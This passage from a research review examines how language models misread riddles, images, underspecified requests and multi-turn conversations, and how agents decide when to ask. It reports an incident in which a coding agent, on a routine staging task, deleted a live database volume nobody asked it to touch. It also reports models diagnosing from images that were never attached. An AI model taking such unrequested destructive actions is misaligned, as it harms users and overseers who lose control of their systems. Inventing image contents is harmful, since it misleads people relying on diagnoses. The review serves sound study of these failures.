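The two smaller models also lost 41 to 51 percentage points on the training wording when the pattern came from another type of fact. Making the model larger did not solve the problem.

The result for antonyms is the clearest sign that a question's pattern can outweigh its meaning. The model gave the expected answer about as often when key words were replaced with antonyms as when they were replaced with synonyms. The table shows that nonsense questions usually did not produce the expected answer, although Shaib and colleagues give an example in which a model replies "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

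The drop between the columns is harder to interpret. Shaib and colleagues used neutral sentences to avoid giving away the topic, such as one saying that a place has a fundamental association with something. The words therefore did not specify which fact to supply, but the pattern reliably did throughout training. When the pattern for genres appeared with the name of a city, the city still suggested a country, but the training also gave good grounds for treating the pattern as part of the question. The training examples did not show whether the model should rely on the pattern or the subject.

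Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. One task was to judge whether a short message was positive or negative. When the instructions used synonyms, accuracy fell from 85% on familiar patterns to 48% on other patterns for OLMo-2-7B, and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

These figures probably overstate the effect of grammar. Shaib and colleagues counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and unfamiliar otherwise. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a close synonym too, whatever the reason. It is also unknown whether GPT-4o was trained on these instructions. The experiment with OLMo-2's new training data avoids both problems. It shows what can happen when pattern and topic always go together, but it doesn't measure how often they do in ordinary training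 data.

### Newer models and longer reasoning

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as described, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests also contain numbers that invite a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to go ahead in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had got wrong during development, so these figures do not measure how often such failures occur in everyday use.

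In 21.7% of cases, GPT-5.5 recognised the problem but complied anyway, so not all of the failures were misreadings. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four other models and pointed out the obstacle or asked about it separately, more than 90% of the answers became correct. They conclude that models have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it. However, the models had already noticed the obstacle in these cases, so the result provides little evidence about cases where they missed it completely.

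Prompting models to check first whether a task is feasible raised their scores substantially. But every request in the benchmark is impossible, so scores would also rise if the prompt made models more likely to treat any request as impossible, including ordinary ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before answering helps. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning, and Jo tested Sonnet 4.6 the same way, so their results may understate what these models can do. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it replies, had the second-highest selectivity in the tests by Li and colleagues but avoided only 23.8% of the traps set by Wu and colleagues.

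In the tests by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the reasoning model o3 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on the altered puzzles. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 8 points. The models in each pair also differ in ways other than whether they reason before answering. A better test would give the same paired questions to one model with reasoning on and off. Li and colleagues tested each model only at its default reasoning setting.

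Developers have released stronger models since these studies, so current failure rates may be lower.

### Misreading or fair guess?

Some of these questions are odd, so an unexpected answer may reflect a reasonable guess about what the user meant. People who know they need their car at the car wash have little reason to ask whether to walk there, so the question might suggest that walking is possible, perhaps because the car is already there.

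The models' replies do little to support this defence. Jo found that about 70% of the wrong answers gave only the distance as a reason, and about 20% added others, such as saving fuel. In the remaining 10%, the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. If the models had assumed that the car was already there, some of the replies should have mentioned it. The wrong answers that overlooked the car are best described as misreadings, because the purpose of the trip should have settled the choice.

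The best guess about which version of a riddle someone means depends on how often people mistype it compared with how often they change it deliberately. Suppose 10,000 people send an assistant a version of the cowboy riddle, and one in 1,000 of those who mean the original types "Monday" by accident. If 100 people deliberately ask the altered version, there will be about 10 accidental Mondays and 100 deliberate ones, so the assistant should take the word literally. If only one person does, a "Monday" is about ten times as likely to be a mistake as to be deliberate.

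Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar objection, that it is rational to look for a trick if nearly all riddle-like questions in the training data have one. They reply that the models still fail to check whether this particular question needs a trick. The reply is fair when the changed words make the literal answer obvious, as they do in most of the look-alikes. It is weaker for questions that end with "What am I?", because that ending suggests that the asker wants a riddle's answer.

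An assistant can also state its guess about what the user meant. In the altered ant puzzle, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which sounds like a mistake. One model wrote that it interpreted this as picking a direction at random, then solved the original puzzle. Its answer did not match the official one, but the user could see which question it had answered and correct the assumption.

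## Do vision-language models report what the image shows or what they expect?

A vision-language model can answer a question about a picture from what the picture shows or from what such pictures usually show. If the model is asked how many ears the rabbit has in an ordinary picture, both lead to the answer "two", so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one the model used.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as lists of numbers. To let the model process images, developers usually add a vision encoder, a separate network that divides an image into small patches and computes numbers describing each one. A trained connection then converts these numbers into the form the language model uses for words. In the models that *Mirage Probes* examined, the resulting image tokens come before the question, and the language model processes everything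 as one sequence.

For each word of its answer, the model calculates how much weight, or attention, to give each earlier token. Nothing in the design forces it to give the image tokens much weight. It has also learned from a vast amount of text that rabbits have two ears, so once it recognises a rabbit, it may answer "two" without counting the ears in the image.

### Rabbits with four ears

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 554 pairs of generated images. One image in each pair shows a familiar subject, such as a rabbit with two ears. The other shows the same scene with the number of one part changed, such as four ears instead of two. The model is asked the same question about both images, so the wording cannot reveal which count is right.

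Sixteen models chose from four possible answers, with reasoning switched off. On average, they answered correctly for 91.6% of the usual images and 49.5% of the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on the usual images, with 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B did best on the altered images, with 64.6%.

People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. These scores come from majority votes among 25 people who had passed a short counting test, so one person would probably do slightly worse. Still, the altered images were clearly easy to read.

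The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong count for 11.4%, so 77% of their errors were the usual count. If errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options, that share would have been 33%. The usual count still made up 74% of errors when the models had to complete a sentence instead of choosing an option, so the options themselves don't explain the pattern.

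The images did affect the answers. The models gave the usual count for 91.6% of the usual images and 39.1% of the altered ones. Their selectivity was about 0.53, compared with at least 0.96 for people.

Some of the errors probably reflect difficulty with counting. Accuracy on altered images was 69% when the right answer was two and 20% when it was seven or more. But the models also did badly when the right answer was zero or one, which usually meant that a part, such as a leg, was missing. They gave the usual count for 64 to 67% of images with missing parts, which contain little to contradict that count, and for 22 to 36% of images with extra parts.

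### What triggers the usual answer

To find the cause, Alzahrani and colleagues changed the question, the images and the way the models processed them:

| Change | Models | Accuracy on altered images | Share of usual-count answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a general name, such as "animal" for "parrot" | 16 | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Blur everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
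| Warn that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 points | −4.8 points |
| Let the model reason first | 4 | +3.8 points | −3.2 points |
| Increase attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 points | −4.0 points |

The general name made no difference, so the models must mainly recognise the parrot from the image rather than from the word. The improvement from blurring fits this explanation, because blurring makes the subject harder to recognise. But blurring also shows the model which parts matter, and this could help too. The gain for reasoning comes from a single run with some randomness in the answers, so part of it may be chance.

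The small effect of the warning is more informative. Preferring the usual count is not always a mistake, because a model should combine what it sees with how common each possibility is:

odds of four ears after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the visible details would be if the rabbit had four ears than if it had two. Suppose that ratio is 20 for a blurry picture, and one rabbit picture in 1,000 shows four ears. The odds of four ears are then about 1 to 50, so two is the better answer. If a warning made the model treat both counts as equally common, the same picture would give odds of 20 to 1 for four ears.

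A model that weighed evidence this way should therefore become much more accurate after a warning, but average accuracy rose only to 53.8%. Either the warning hardly changed the models' expectations, or the visible details had too little influence on their answers.

### Evidence that reaches the model but not the answer

Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention two models gave to the parts they were asked to count. Gemma-3-4B gave these parts 19.6% more attention when its answer was correct than when it was wrong, and Qwen3-VL-8B gave them 35.2% more. This correlation doesn't establish that more attention leads to correct answers, because large, clear parts could both attract more attention and be easier to count.

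They therefore increased the attention directly. Attention weights add up to 1, so multiplying the weight of some tokens by α and rescaling changes their share from A to:

αA / (αA + 1 − A)

With α = 3, a share of 2% becomes about 5.8%. The researchers did this in 5 to 10% of the model's attention heads, parallel units that each calculate their own weights. In some versions, they also hid the rest of the image from those heads. Accuracy on altered images rose in all 14 models, by 0.9 to 5.8 points.

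These gains are best cases, because Alzahrani and colleagues tried 12 settings for each model and kept the best. The method relies on boxes that people drew around the counted parts, so it tells the model where to look, although they describe it as adding no information. The results suggest that the models had failed to use some of the evidence they had, but most of the errors remained.

In an earlier experiment, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the vision encoder's output contained the evidence for a correct count. For *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers, to count animals' legs from that output. The probe was 95.26% accurate. Five leading models of the time, given pictures of animals with an extra leg, counted correctly in only 2.12% of cases.

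The comparison is indirect because outsiders cannot inspect those five models, so the probe had to use encoders from open models. A probe might also pick up traces of image editing rather than the legs. But together with the attention results, the comparison suggests that much of the failure happens after the encoder has processed the image.

A model can also represent a distinction and still answer badly because its threshold is wrong. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B could tell if captions were sarcastic about a picture. The model's internal score ranked a sarcastic caption above a non-sarcastic one about 90% of the time, but the model judged both captions correctly for only 13.4% of pictures because it answered "no" to nearly everything. The wording of the captions was enough to tell them apart, so this is an example of a model not using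 information it has, and it isn't evidence about vision.

### Other images and tools

The forerunner of CounterCount was a test by Vo and colleagues, whose main results come from models that are now old. The five models answered every question about unaltered animals, logos, flags and game boards correctly. On seven kinds of altered or unusual images, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched what would be expected instead of what the image showed.

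The earlier test included harder tasks than CounterCount, so the difference between 17% accuracy on the earlier test and 49.5% on CounterCount does not measure progress. For example, accuracy in the earlier test was 0.44% on altered car logos, which were often tiny.

Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%, a much larger gain than blurring produced in CounterCount. Backgrounds can mislead vision-language models, as they do image classifiers, but some of the gain may come from the picture being simpler without one.

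An expectation can also come from the image itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models could not have known the pattern from training, yet 43% of their answers about that cell gave the number that would have fit the pattern.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, checked for the same problem in a wider range of images, including web photos and brain scans. In the scans, they replaced the tumour with the same tumour from another type of scan, so its brightness no longer fitted the surrounding tissue. Their benchmark, PriVE-Bench, also covers missing objects, altered logos and objects in unusual colours.

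GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the original images to 46.7% on the altered ones, where 51.3% of its answers matched the usual expectation. The problem therefore extends beyond counting and beyond images from one generator. However, the prompts mentioned the usual expectation before asking the question, so the test partly measures how easily text can mislead a model.

The models often failed to use the evidence even when it was easy to see. Enlarging the relevant area, which should help if the models simply miss small details, had an average effect close to zero across all eight models and lowered accuracy on counting questions. The best enlarged view did raise accuracy by 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 11.8 for Claude Sonnet 4. Showing the original and altered images together helped seven of the eight models, but the other lost 8 points.

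### Answers without an image

Asadi and colleagues found that models can describe an image from expectation alone, even when no image is attached. Asked the same question about a missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Telling the models to rely on visual evidence made them describe missing images more often, and most then did so 90 to 100% of the time.

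Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without attaching any image. They falsely told the model that one was attached. It diagnosed a disease more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the common answers. The experiment shows what could happen if an upload fails and the software still reports an attachment.

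To measure how much benchmark accuracy depends on images, they defined a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

For four models on six benchmarks, the average was 70 to 80%. But the score includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no benchmark, guessing is right half the time, so a model with 70% accuracy with images would have a mirage score of 71% even if the questions gave nothing away. Subtracting the accuracy of random guessing, c, from both figures corrects for this:

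(accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

The published counts allow this correction for GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |

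GPT-5.1 therefore kept about half of its advantage over guessing when it was given no images. Gemini 3 Pro depended more on the images. Its accuracy on MicroVQA was 68.8% with images and 32.1% without, so the images added more than half of its accuracy. This contradicts Asadi and colleagues' claim that the images added less than half for every model and benchmark.

GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that when a model behaves as if it had an image, it can exploit hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when asked to guess. The instruction to guess could also have led the model to put less effort into its answers. In either case, developers who look for flawed questions by asking a model to guess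 will miss some of them.

### Flawed benchmarks or blind models?

High accuracy without images may mean that the benchmarks are flawed, not that the models fail to use images. If a question gives away its answer, a model can answer correctly without an image and still use the image when there is one.

Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the leading vision-language models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions must have contained clues to the answers.

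Their cleaning method, B-Clean, tests every model in a comparison without images and removes each question that at least one of them answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with images. The method also removes good questions, because some answers are lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently, the share of questions that at least one got right would be:

1 − (1 − c)³

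This is 49% with five options and 58% with four. The actual results for three models, two of which appear here, were:

| Benchmark | Removed | Expected from guessing | GPT-5.1 with images, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro with images, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 77% | 49% | 61.5% → 15.4% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 74% | 49% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 75% | 58% | 76.0% → 67.1% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

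On MMMU-Pro, both models answered most of the remaining questions correctly with images, although neither had answered any of them correctly without images, so they must have used the images. On MicroVQA, their accuracy fell to about 20%, the rate expected from guessing. They may have made little use of the microscope images, or the remaining questions may have been unusually hard. B-Clean keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, so it can make a benchmark harder as well as cleaner.

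A paired test such as CounterCount can separate the two explanations, because clues in the question cannot produce the right answer for both images. Its results show that models underuse images even when the question contains no clues to the answer. A medical version would need two scans with different correct answers for each question. Until someone runs such a test, high accuracy without images is stronger evidence about the medical benchmarks than about how models treat a real scan.

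Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision–Language Models See or Guess?*, instead varied the wording, using four phrasings for each of 540 images. They wrote the hardest phrasing to reveal as little as possible. Further training improved a small model's accuracy on all four, and the gains carried over to a test set unlike the training data. Training therefore seems able to reduce some of the reliance on text.

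### One failure or two?

*Mirage Probes* argues that models produce answers without visual support in two ways. The first is textual bias, where the model answers from clues in the question and ignores the image. The second is a spurious image, where the model forms an internal representation of something that isn't there and answers from that. If this is right, removing clues from questions would help with textual biases but not with spurious images.

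The study looked for these failures when an image was present. It labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words after the image was removed, and non-mirage-like if the model instead pointed out that the image was missing. Rephrasing a question slightly sometimes changed the label, which produced pairs with the same image and almost the same question but different labels. Linear probes trained on such pairs from two open models identified the label 57 to 75% of the time, compared with 45 to 67% for a classifier that used only the text of the answers.

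Another probe used the difference between the model's internal numbers with and without the image, and reached 97% in one case. This result is partly circular because the label depends on whether the model noticed the missing image, and the probe's input includes the internal numbers from that same run.

The argument for two failures rests on differences between benchmarks. To measure how much a question's text helps a model, *Mirage Probes* defines the Prior Harnessing Index:

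PHI = log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For the smaller model, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, the average was −0.41, so the question made the correct answer less likely. Yet the models gave many mirage-like answers there, and the probes usually identified them more accurately than on the other benchmarks. The study attributes this to VQA-RAD producing mainly spurious images, while the other benchmarks produce a mixture of both failures.

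Some of this has simpler explanations. VQA-RAD contains many yes-or-no questions, so answers with and without the image will often agree by chance. A model that reads a normal scan correctly may also give the same answer as one that merely expects a normal scan. Probes were also no more accurate when trained separately on questions that seemed to need an image and questions that did not, although separating the two failures should have made each easier to detect.

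*Mirage Probes* presents the distinction as a hypothesis and does not test a remedy. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when an image was missing or wrong. The remaining failures were concentrated where wrong images were hard to tell from the right ones, so they may come from an inability to distinguish two real images rather than from either proposed mechanism. Researchers could test for spurious images directly by removing the suspected false representation from inside a model and checking whether its answer changes with the question and the real image unchanged.

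## What do AI systems do when a request leaves something out?

An underspecified request omits or leaves open something that a system needs to identify the intended task. These gaps are often harder to notice than a forgotten image attachment. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent only to "handle" a request for money. The user might want the agent to pay, refuse or just report the request, but the agent pays without checking.

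Whether a request is underspecified depends on its context as well as its words. "Handle it" would be clear if the user had earlier told the agent to pay all bills under $50.

### Gaps in goals, context and constraints

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, sort gaps by the kind of information they affect. The goal is what the finished work should be, the context is the files, people and tools the work involves, and the constraints are the limits on what the agent may do. Each kind of information can be ambiguous, so that several readings are reasonable, or missing. Three of their tasks show the difference:

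| Gap | Full request | Ambiguous version | Missing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Count the lines in a file and submit the number. | Pick a suitable summary of the file. | Names the file but gives no task. |
| Context | Write a sales report from the one authoritative source. | Work out the right context from the available sources. | Doesn't say which source to use or how to submit the report. |
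| Constraint | Schedule a meeting without opening protected profiles or validation packets. | Avoid clearly secret material, and decide whether the profile is needed. | Contains no ban on opening them. |

Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 48 office and programming tasks, one with the full request and six that each had a different type of gap. They tested five models in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its context and carries out its tool calls. They ran each version three times with every combination of model and harness, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent completed the intended task and met all the constraints in the full request, including any missing from the version it received. Nobody replied when an agent asked a question.

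| Version | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Asked a question | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full request | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
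| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Gaps in the goal lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points on average, and gaps in context lowered it by 51.3. Gaps in constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance by 73.0.

The low completion rates are weak evidence that agents misread the requests, because an agent that knows only a file's name cannot tell that the user wants a line count. An agent that asked for the missing information and waited for an answer was also counted as not completing the task.

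An agent misreads an underspecified request if it treats an open question as settled. A paired test can detect this by comparing how often the agent asks for clarification when information is missing and when the request is complete. Huang and colleagues report results for the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. It stopped and asked, without having broken a rule, in 39.0% of runs with a missing goal and 0.7% of runs with the full request. The difference between these rates, its selectivity for asking, was about 0.38. Selectivity was about 0.09 for missing context and roughly zero for missing constraints.

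### Breaking a rule that nobody stated

Every agent that completed a task with missing constraints broke at least one of those constraints. This probably doesn't count as misreading, because the agents were never given the constraints they broke.

In the meeting task, the full request banned access to the protected material, and the tool descriptions warned that it contained private data and credentials. The version with missing constraints dropped both the ban and the warnings and added an instruction to use any readiness or validation material that seemed useful, so an agent that opened the protected material was following the request. The guidelines for writing these versions allowed similar instructions in other tasks.

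The revised tool description offered only "the complete validation packet for this task", so an agent could not have known from it that the packet held credentials. People do rely on unstated rules. A new employee who has to schedule a meeting should know not to open a file of passwords, even if nobody has said so, but the employee can recognise such a file.

The version with ambiguous constraints is somewhat better evidence because it still banned clearly secret material, but its description presented the packet as part of the submission and didn't mention credentials. The fall in compliance is a good reason for users to state their rules, but it is weak evidence of how well agents read the rules they receive.

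### How often agents ask, and what asking could recover

Agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal but only 4.9% of runs with missing constraints. A likely reason is that a missing goal is easier to notice, since a request can look complete without its constraints.

To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues took each run that asked and replaced its result with the same agent's average result on the full request. The gain in success is then:

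gain = share of runs that asked × average improvement among those runs

The estimated gain from answering agents' questions is about 24 percentage points for missing goals (0.318 × 0.755) and about 3 points for missing constraints (0.049 × 0.648). The gain is small for constraints mainly because so few agents asked. When agents did ask, answers would have helped nearly as much as for missing goals. Both estimates are optimistic because they assume complete answers and ignore any rules an agent broke before asking.

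The harness strongly affected how often agents asked. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw but only 3.0% in OpenClaw, so a model that rarely asks in one harness may ask often in another.

### How an early guess persists

Users also leave things out because they intend to add them later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a language model play a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours. The correct answer is five hours, because 8 snowballs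 melt per hour and Jay gains only 12.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from about 90% with the complete instruction to 65% when the user revealed it piece by piece. The models' best attempts were only slightly worse with piecemeal instructions, but the gap between best and worst attempts grew considerably. These models are now old, but later studies have found similar drops.

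A model in these conversations has all the necessary information by the last turn, unlike an agent with a missing goal. If it then fails a problem it could solve from a single message, it has probably misread the conversation. Laban and colleagues found that models answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on their own wrong answers. Those answers stay in the conversation, so the model processes them along with the user's words whenever it replies.

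Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that an early guess is reasonable because training rewards helpful answers over repeated questions. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between how a particular user communicates and how the model expects an average user to. For example, a user who ignores a wrong answer and adds another detail may mean that the answer was wrong, but the model may take the lack of an objection as agreement. On this view, larger models and better training alone cannot solve the problem, because the conversation doesn't contain enough information about what the user means.

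Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 averaged 48.5% when it received tasks piece by piece. They reported an average of 92.7% for complete instructions, although the four task scores actually average 91.1%. They then had another model rewrite each conversation as one complete request, which raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6%. Scores for two other models rose by 20 and 21 points.

This recovery undermines part of their argument. The rewriting model used the same conversation and general rules drawn from a few earlier examples, so that conversation must have contained much of the information. One rule was to collect the details the user had given and ignore the assistant's replies. This rule helps, which is consistent with Laban and colleagues' claim that models rely too much on their earlier answers.

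Liu and colleagues are right that the simulated user is unusually passive. A real user would often object to a wrong answer, which could make the drop smaller. Their results also make simple forgetting an unlikely explanation for the drop. A memory system that retrieved earlier facts raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while rewriting the request raised it to 73.9%.

### Newer models and changes of mind

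The newest models do much better at coding than at other tasks when a request arrives in pieces. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, compared eight models on tasks given in one message and piece by piece. Three of the strongest scored:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 96% → 93% | 97% → 88% | 98% → 95% |
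| Maths | 95% → 77% | 95% → 65% | 98% → 56% |
| Tool calls | 87% → 41% | 95% → 51% | 94% → 38% |
| Database queries | 94% → 43% | 94% → 42% | 93% → 36% |

The database results need caution because five of the eight models scored 42 or 43% when they received the request piece by piece, even though they differ greatly in size and ability. Such similar scores suggest that something in the test itself made many of the tasks nearly impossible.

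Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) found smaller drops with different tasks in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. They simulated users who added details, changed them and switched tasks, six times per conversation. GPT-5.5's score fell from 99% to 80.5% in maths, from 80% to 71% in database queries and from 86% to 80% in coding. Some other models scored 0% in coding after these changes, but Tack and colleagues report that several of them had used up their allowance of tool calls, which is not a misreading.

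The clearest evidence of misreading comes from conversations in which the user considers a change and rejects it. In one task, a user who is buying four bags asks about buying two instead, then decides against it. The correct total is still $300, and a model that answers $150 has used the rejected number. Chen and colleagues found that average accuracy across the eight models was 55.4% when users gave the request piece by piece, and 47.4% when they also proposed and rejected a change. About 60% of the answers that became wrong only after the rejected proposal contained the rejected content.

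Part of this drop occurs even without a rejected change. Two harmless clarifying exchanges, which proposed nothing, lowered accuracy to 51.0%. Accuracy also fell even when everything was in a single message, from 91.7% for the task alone to 84.2% when the message included the proposal and its rejection.

Training can reduce these errors. Chen and colleagues trained four smaller models to answer a full conversation as they would answer a single message containing only the requirements still in force. Average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 51.1%, but most of the gap between full conversations and single messages remained. This is evidence that better training could close the gap.

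### A wrong guess that deleted live data

In a conversation, the user can correct a wrong guess, but an agent with access to live systems may act on a guess before anyone sees it. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, described such a case in April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is used for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

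The agent assumed that deleting the volume would affect only the staging environment, but the volume held the live database. The deletion destroyed the database and the backups stored with it. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. Railway later recovered the data.

The agent went beyond its task, because nobody had asked it to delete anything. Its second mistake was to guess which environment used the volume, which it could have checked without asking anyone. The agent later wrote that it had guessed, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action. Crane also blamed Railway, because its system carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation and accepted an access token that the company had created for a much narrower purpose.

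Tests suggest that more than one agent makes this kind of error. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on harmless but underspecified requests to maintain software and servers. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing. Signs of how much damage an action could do had surprisingly little effect on whether they went ahead.

Developers can add a check between an agent's decision and its action. One built by She and colleagues searches the request, the tool descriptions and the agent's earlier steps for evidence that justifies the agent's choice of tool, the tool's settings and the agent's reading of the request. If the evidence is missing, the check blocks the action and can ask the user to confirm it. On one benchmark, its error rate on actions that did not match the user's intent was 2.1%, compared with 44.3% when a language model judged each action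 without this check. On another, the rates were 18.7% and 32.4%. Such a check might have caught the PocketOS deletion, since nothing in the task called for deleting data.

### When is a question worth asking?

An agent that asked about every detail would be safe but of little use. Suppose that p is the chance that its best guess is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong guess and c is the cost of asking. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when:

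p × L > c

Measure the costs in minutes of the user's time, and let a question cost one minute:

| Open question | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected cost of guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of a draft email | 40% | 2 minutes | 0.8 minutes | Guess |
| Date of a flight | 10% | 120 minutes | 12 minutes | Ask |
| Whether a storage volume is safe to delete | 1% | 6,000 minutes | 60 minutes | Ask |

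An agent that asked only when its confidence was below 80% would get all three wrong. It would ask about the email but book the flight and delete the volume without asking.

The value of a question also depends on what else the agent could do. Suppose that leaving the volume in place would add 10 minutes of work. Without asking, the agent should then leave it, since deleting it would lose an expected 60 minutes. If the agent asks, it can delete the volume in the 99% of cases where that is safe and leave it in the other 1%, which adds an expected 0.1 minutes of work. The question therefore saves an expected 9.9 minutes, which is much less than 60 but still more than the time it takes to ask.

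### Methods that decide when to ask

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a language model make this calculation. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it predicts the possible answers, updates the probabilities and works out how good its best action would then be:

value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

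The agent asks the most valuable question if that question's value exceeds the penalty for asking it, and otherwise acts. Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. In 18 of 20 conditions, it did at least as well as the best of the hand-tuned alternatives, which included rules based on confidence thresholds. The method needed no such tuning, but the experimenters had to set the value of a correct result and the penalty for each question.

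A wrong guess does less harm if the user can easily correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by having the agent compare asking first with acting and then receiving a correction. When simulated users could easily correct its answers, the agent often estimated that a question would add nothing.

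On household tasks without such corrections, the method satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, while a model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44%. The method also asked only about a fifth as many questions as that model. It beat a method that always asked by about 6 points, so some of its advantage may come from how it chooses actions, which is to generate several and pick the best. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for clarification less often as their reasoning effort increased.

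Other methods don't account for how harmful a mistake would be. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes an agent that rates its doubt about the request separately from its doubt about the next action, and asks for clarification when doubt about the request passes a threshold. This keeps the agent from mistaking a difficult task for an unclear one, but the threshold is the same for an email as for a deletion. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to ask questions whose answers make the user's true goal more predictable. Success rose by 3.7%, with 0.3 extra steps per task.

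Researchers can also calculate afterwards whether a question was worth asking, instead of relying on people's opinions. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses planning problems that a computer can solve exactly, so it can measure how much worse a plan becomes without a particular fact.

All methods in which the agent asks questions depend on it noticing that the request leaves something unspecified. If the agent considers only one possible intention, no answer can change its choice, so it calculates that every question has zero value. An agent that is certain a volume belongs to the staging environment will delete it without asking, however much harm a mistake would do.

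## How does training teach a model a task other than the intended one?

A developer training a model, like a user writing a request, cannot spell out everything they want. Developers therefore use a score that stands in for the intended task. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions or answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

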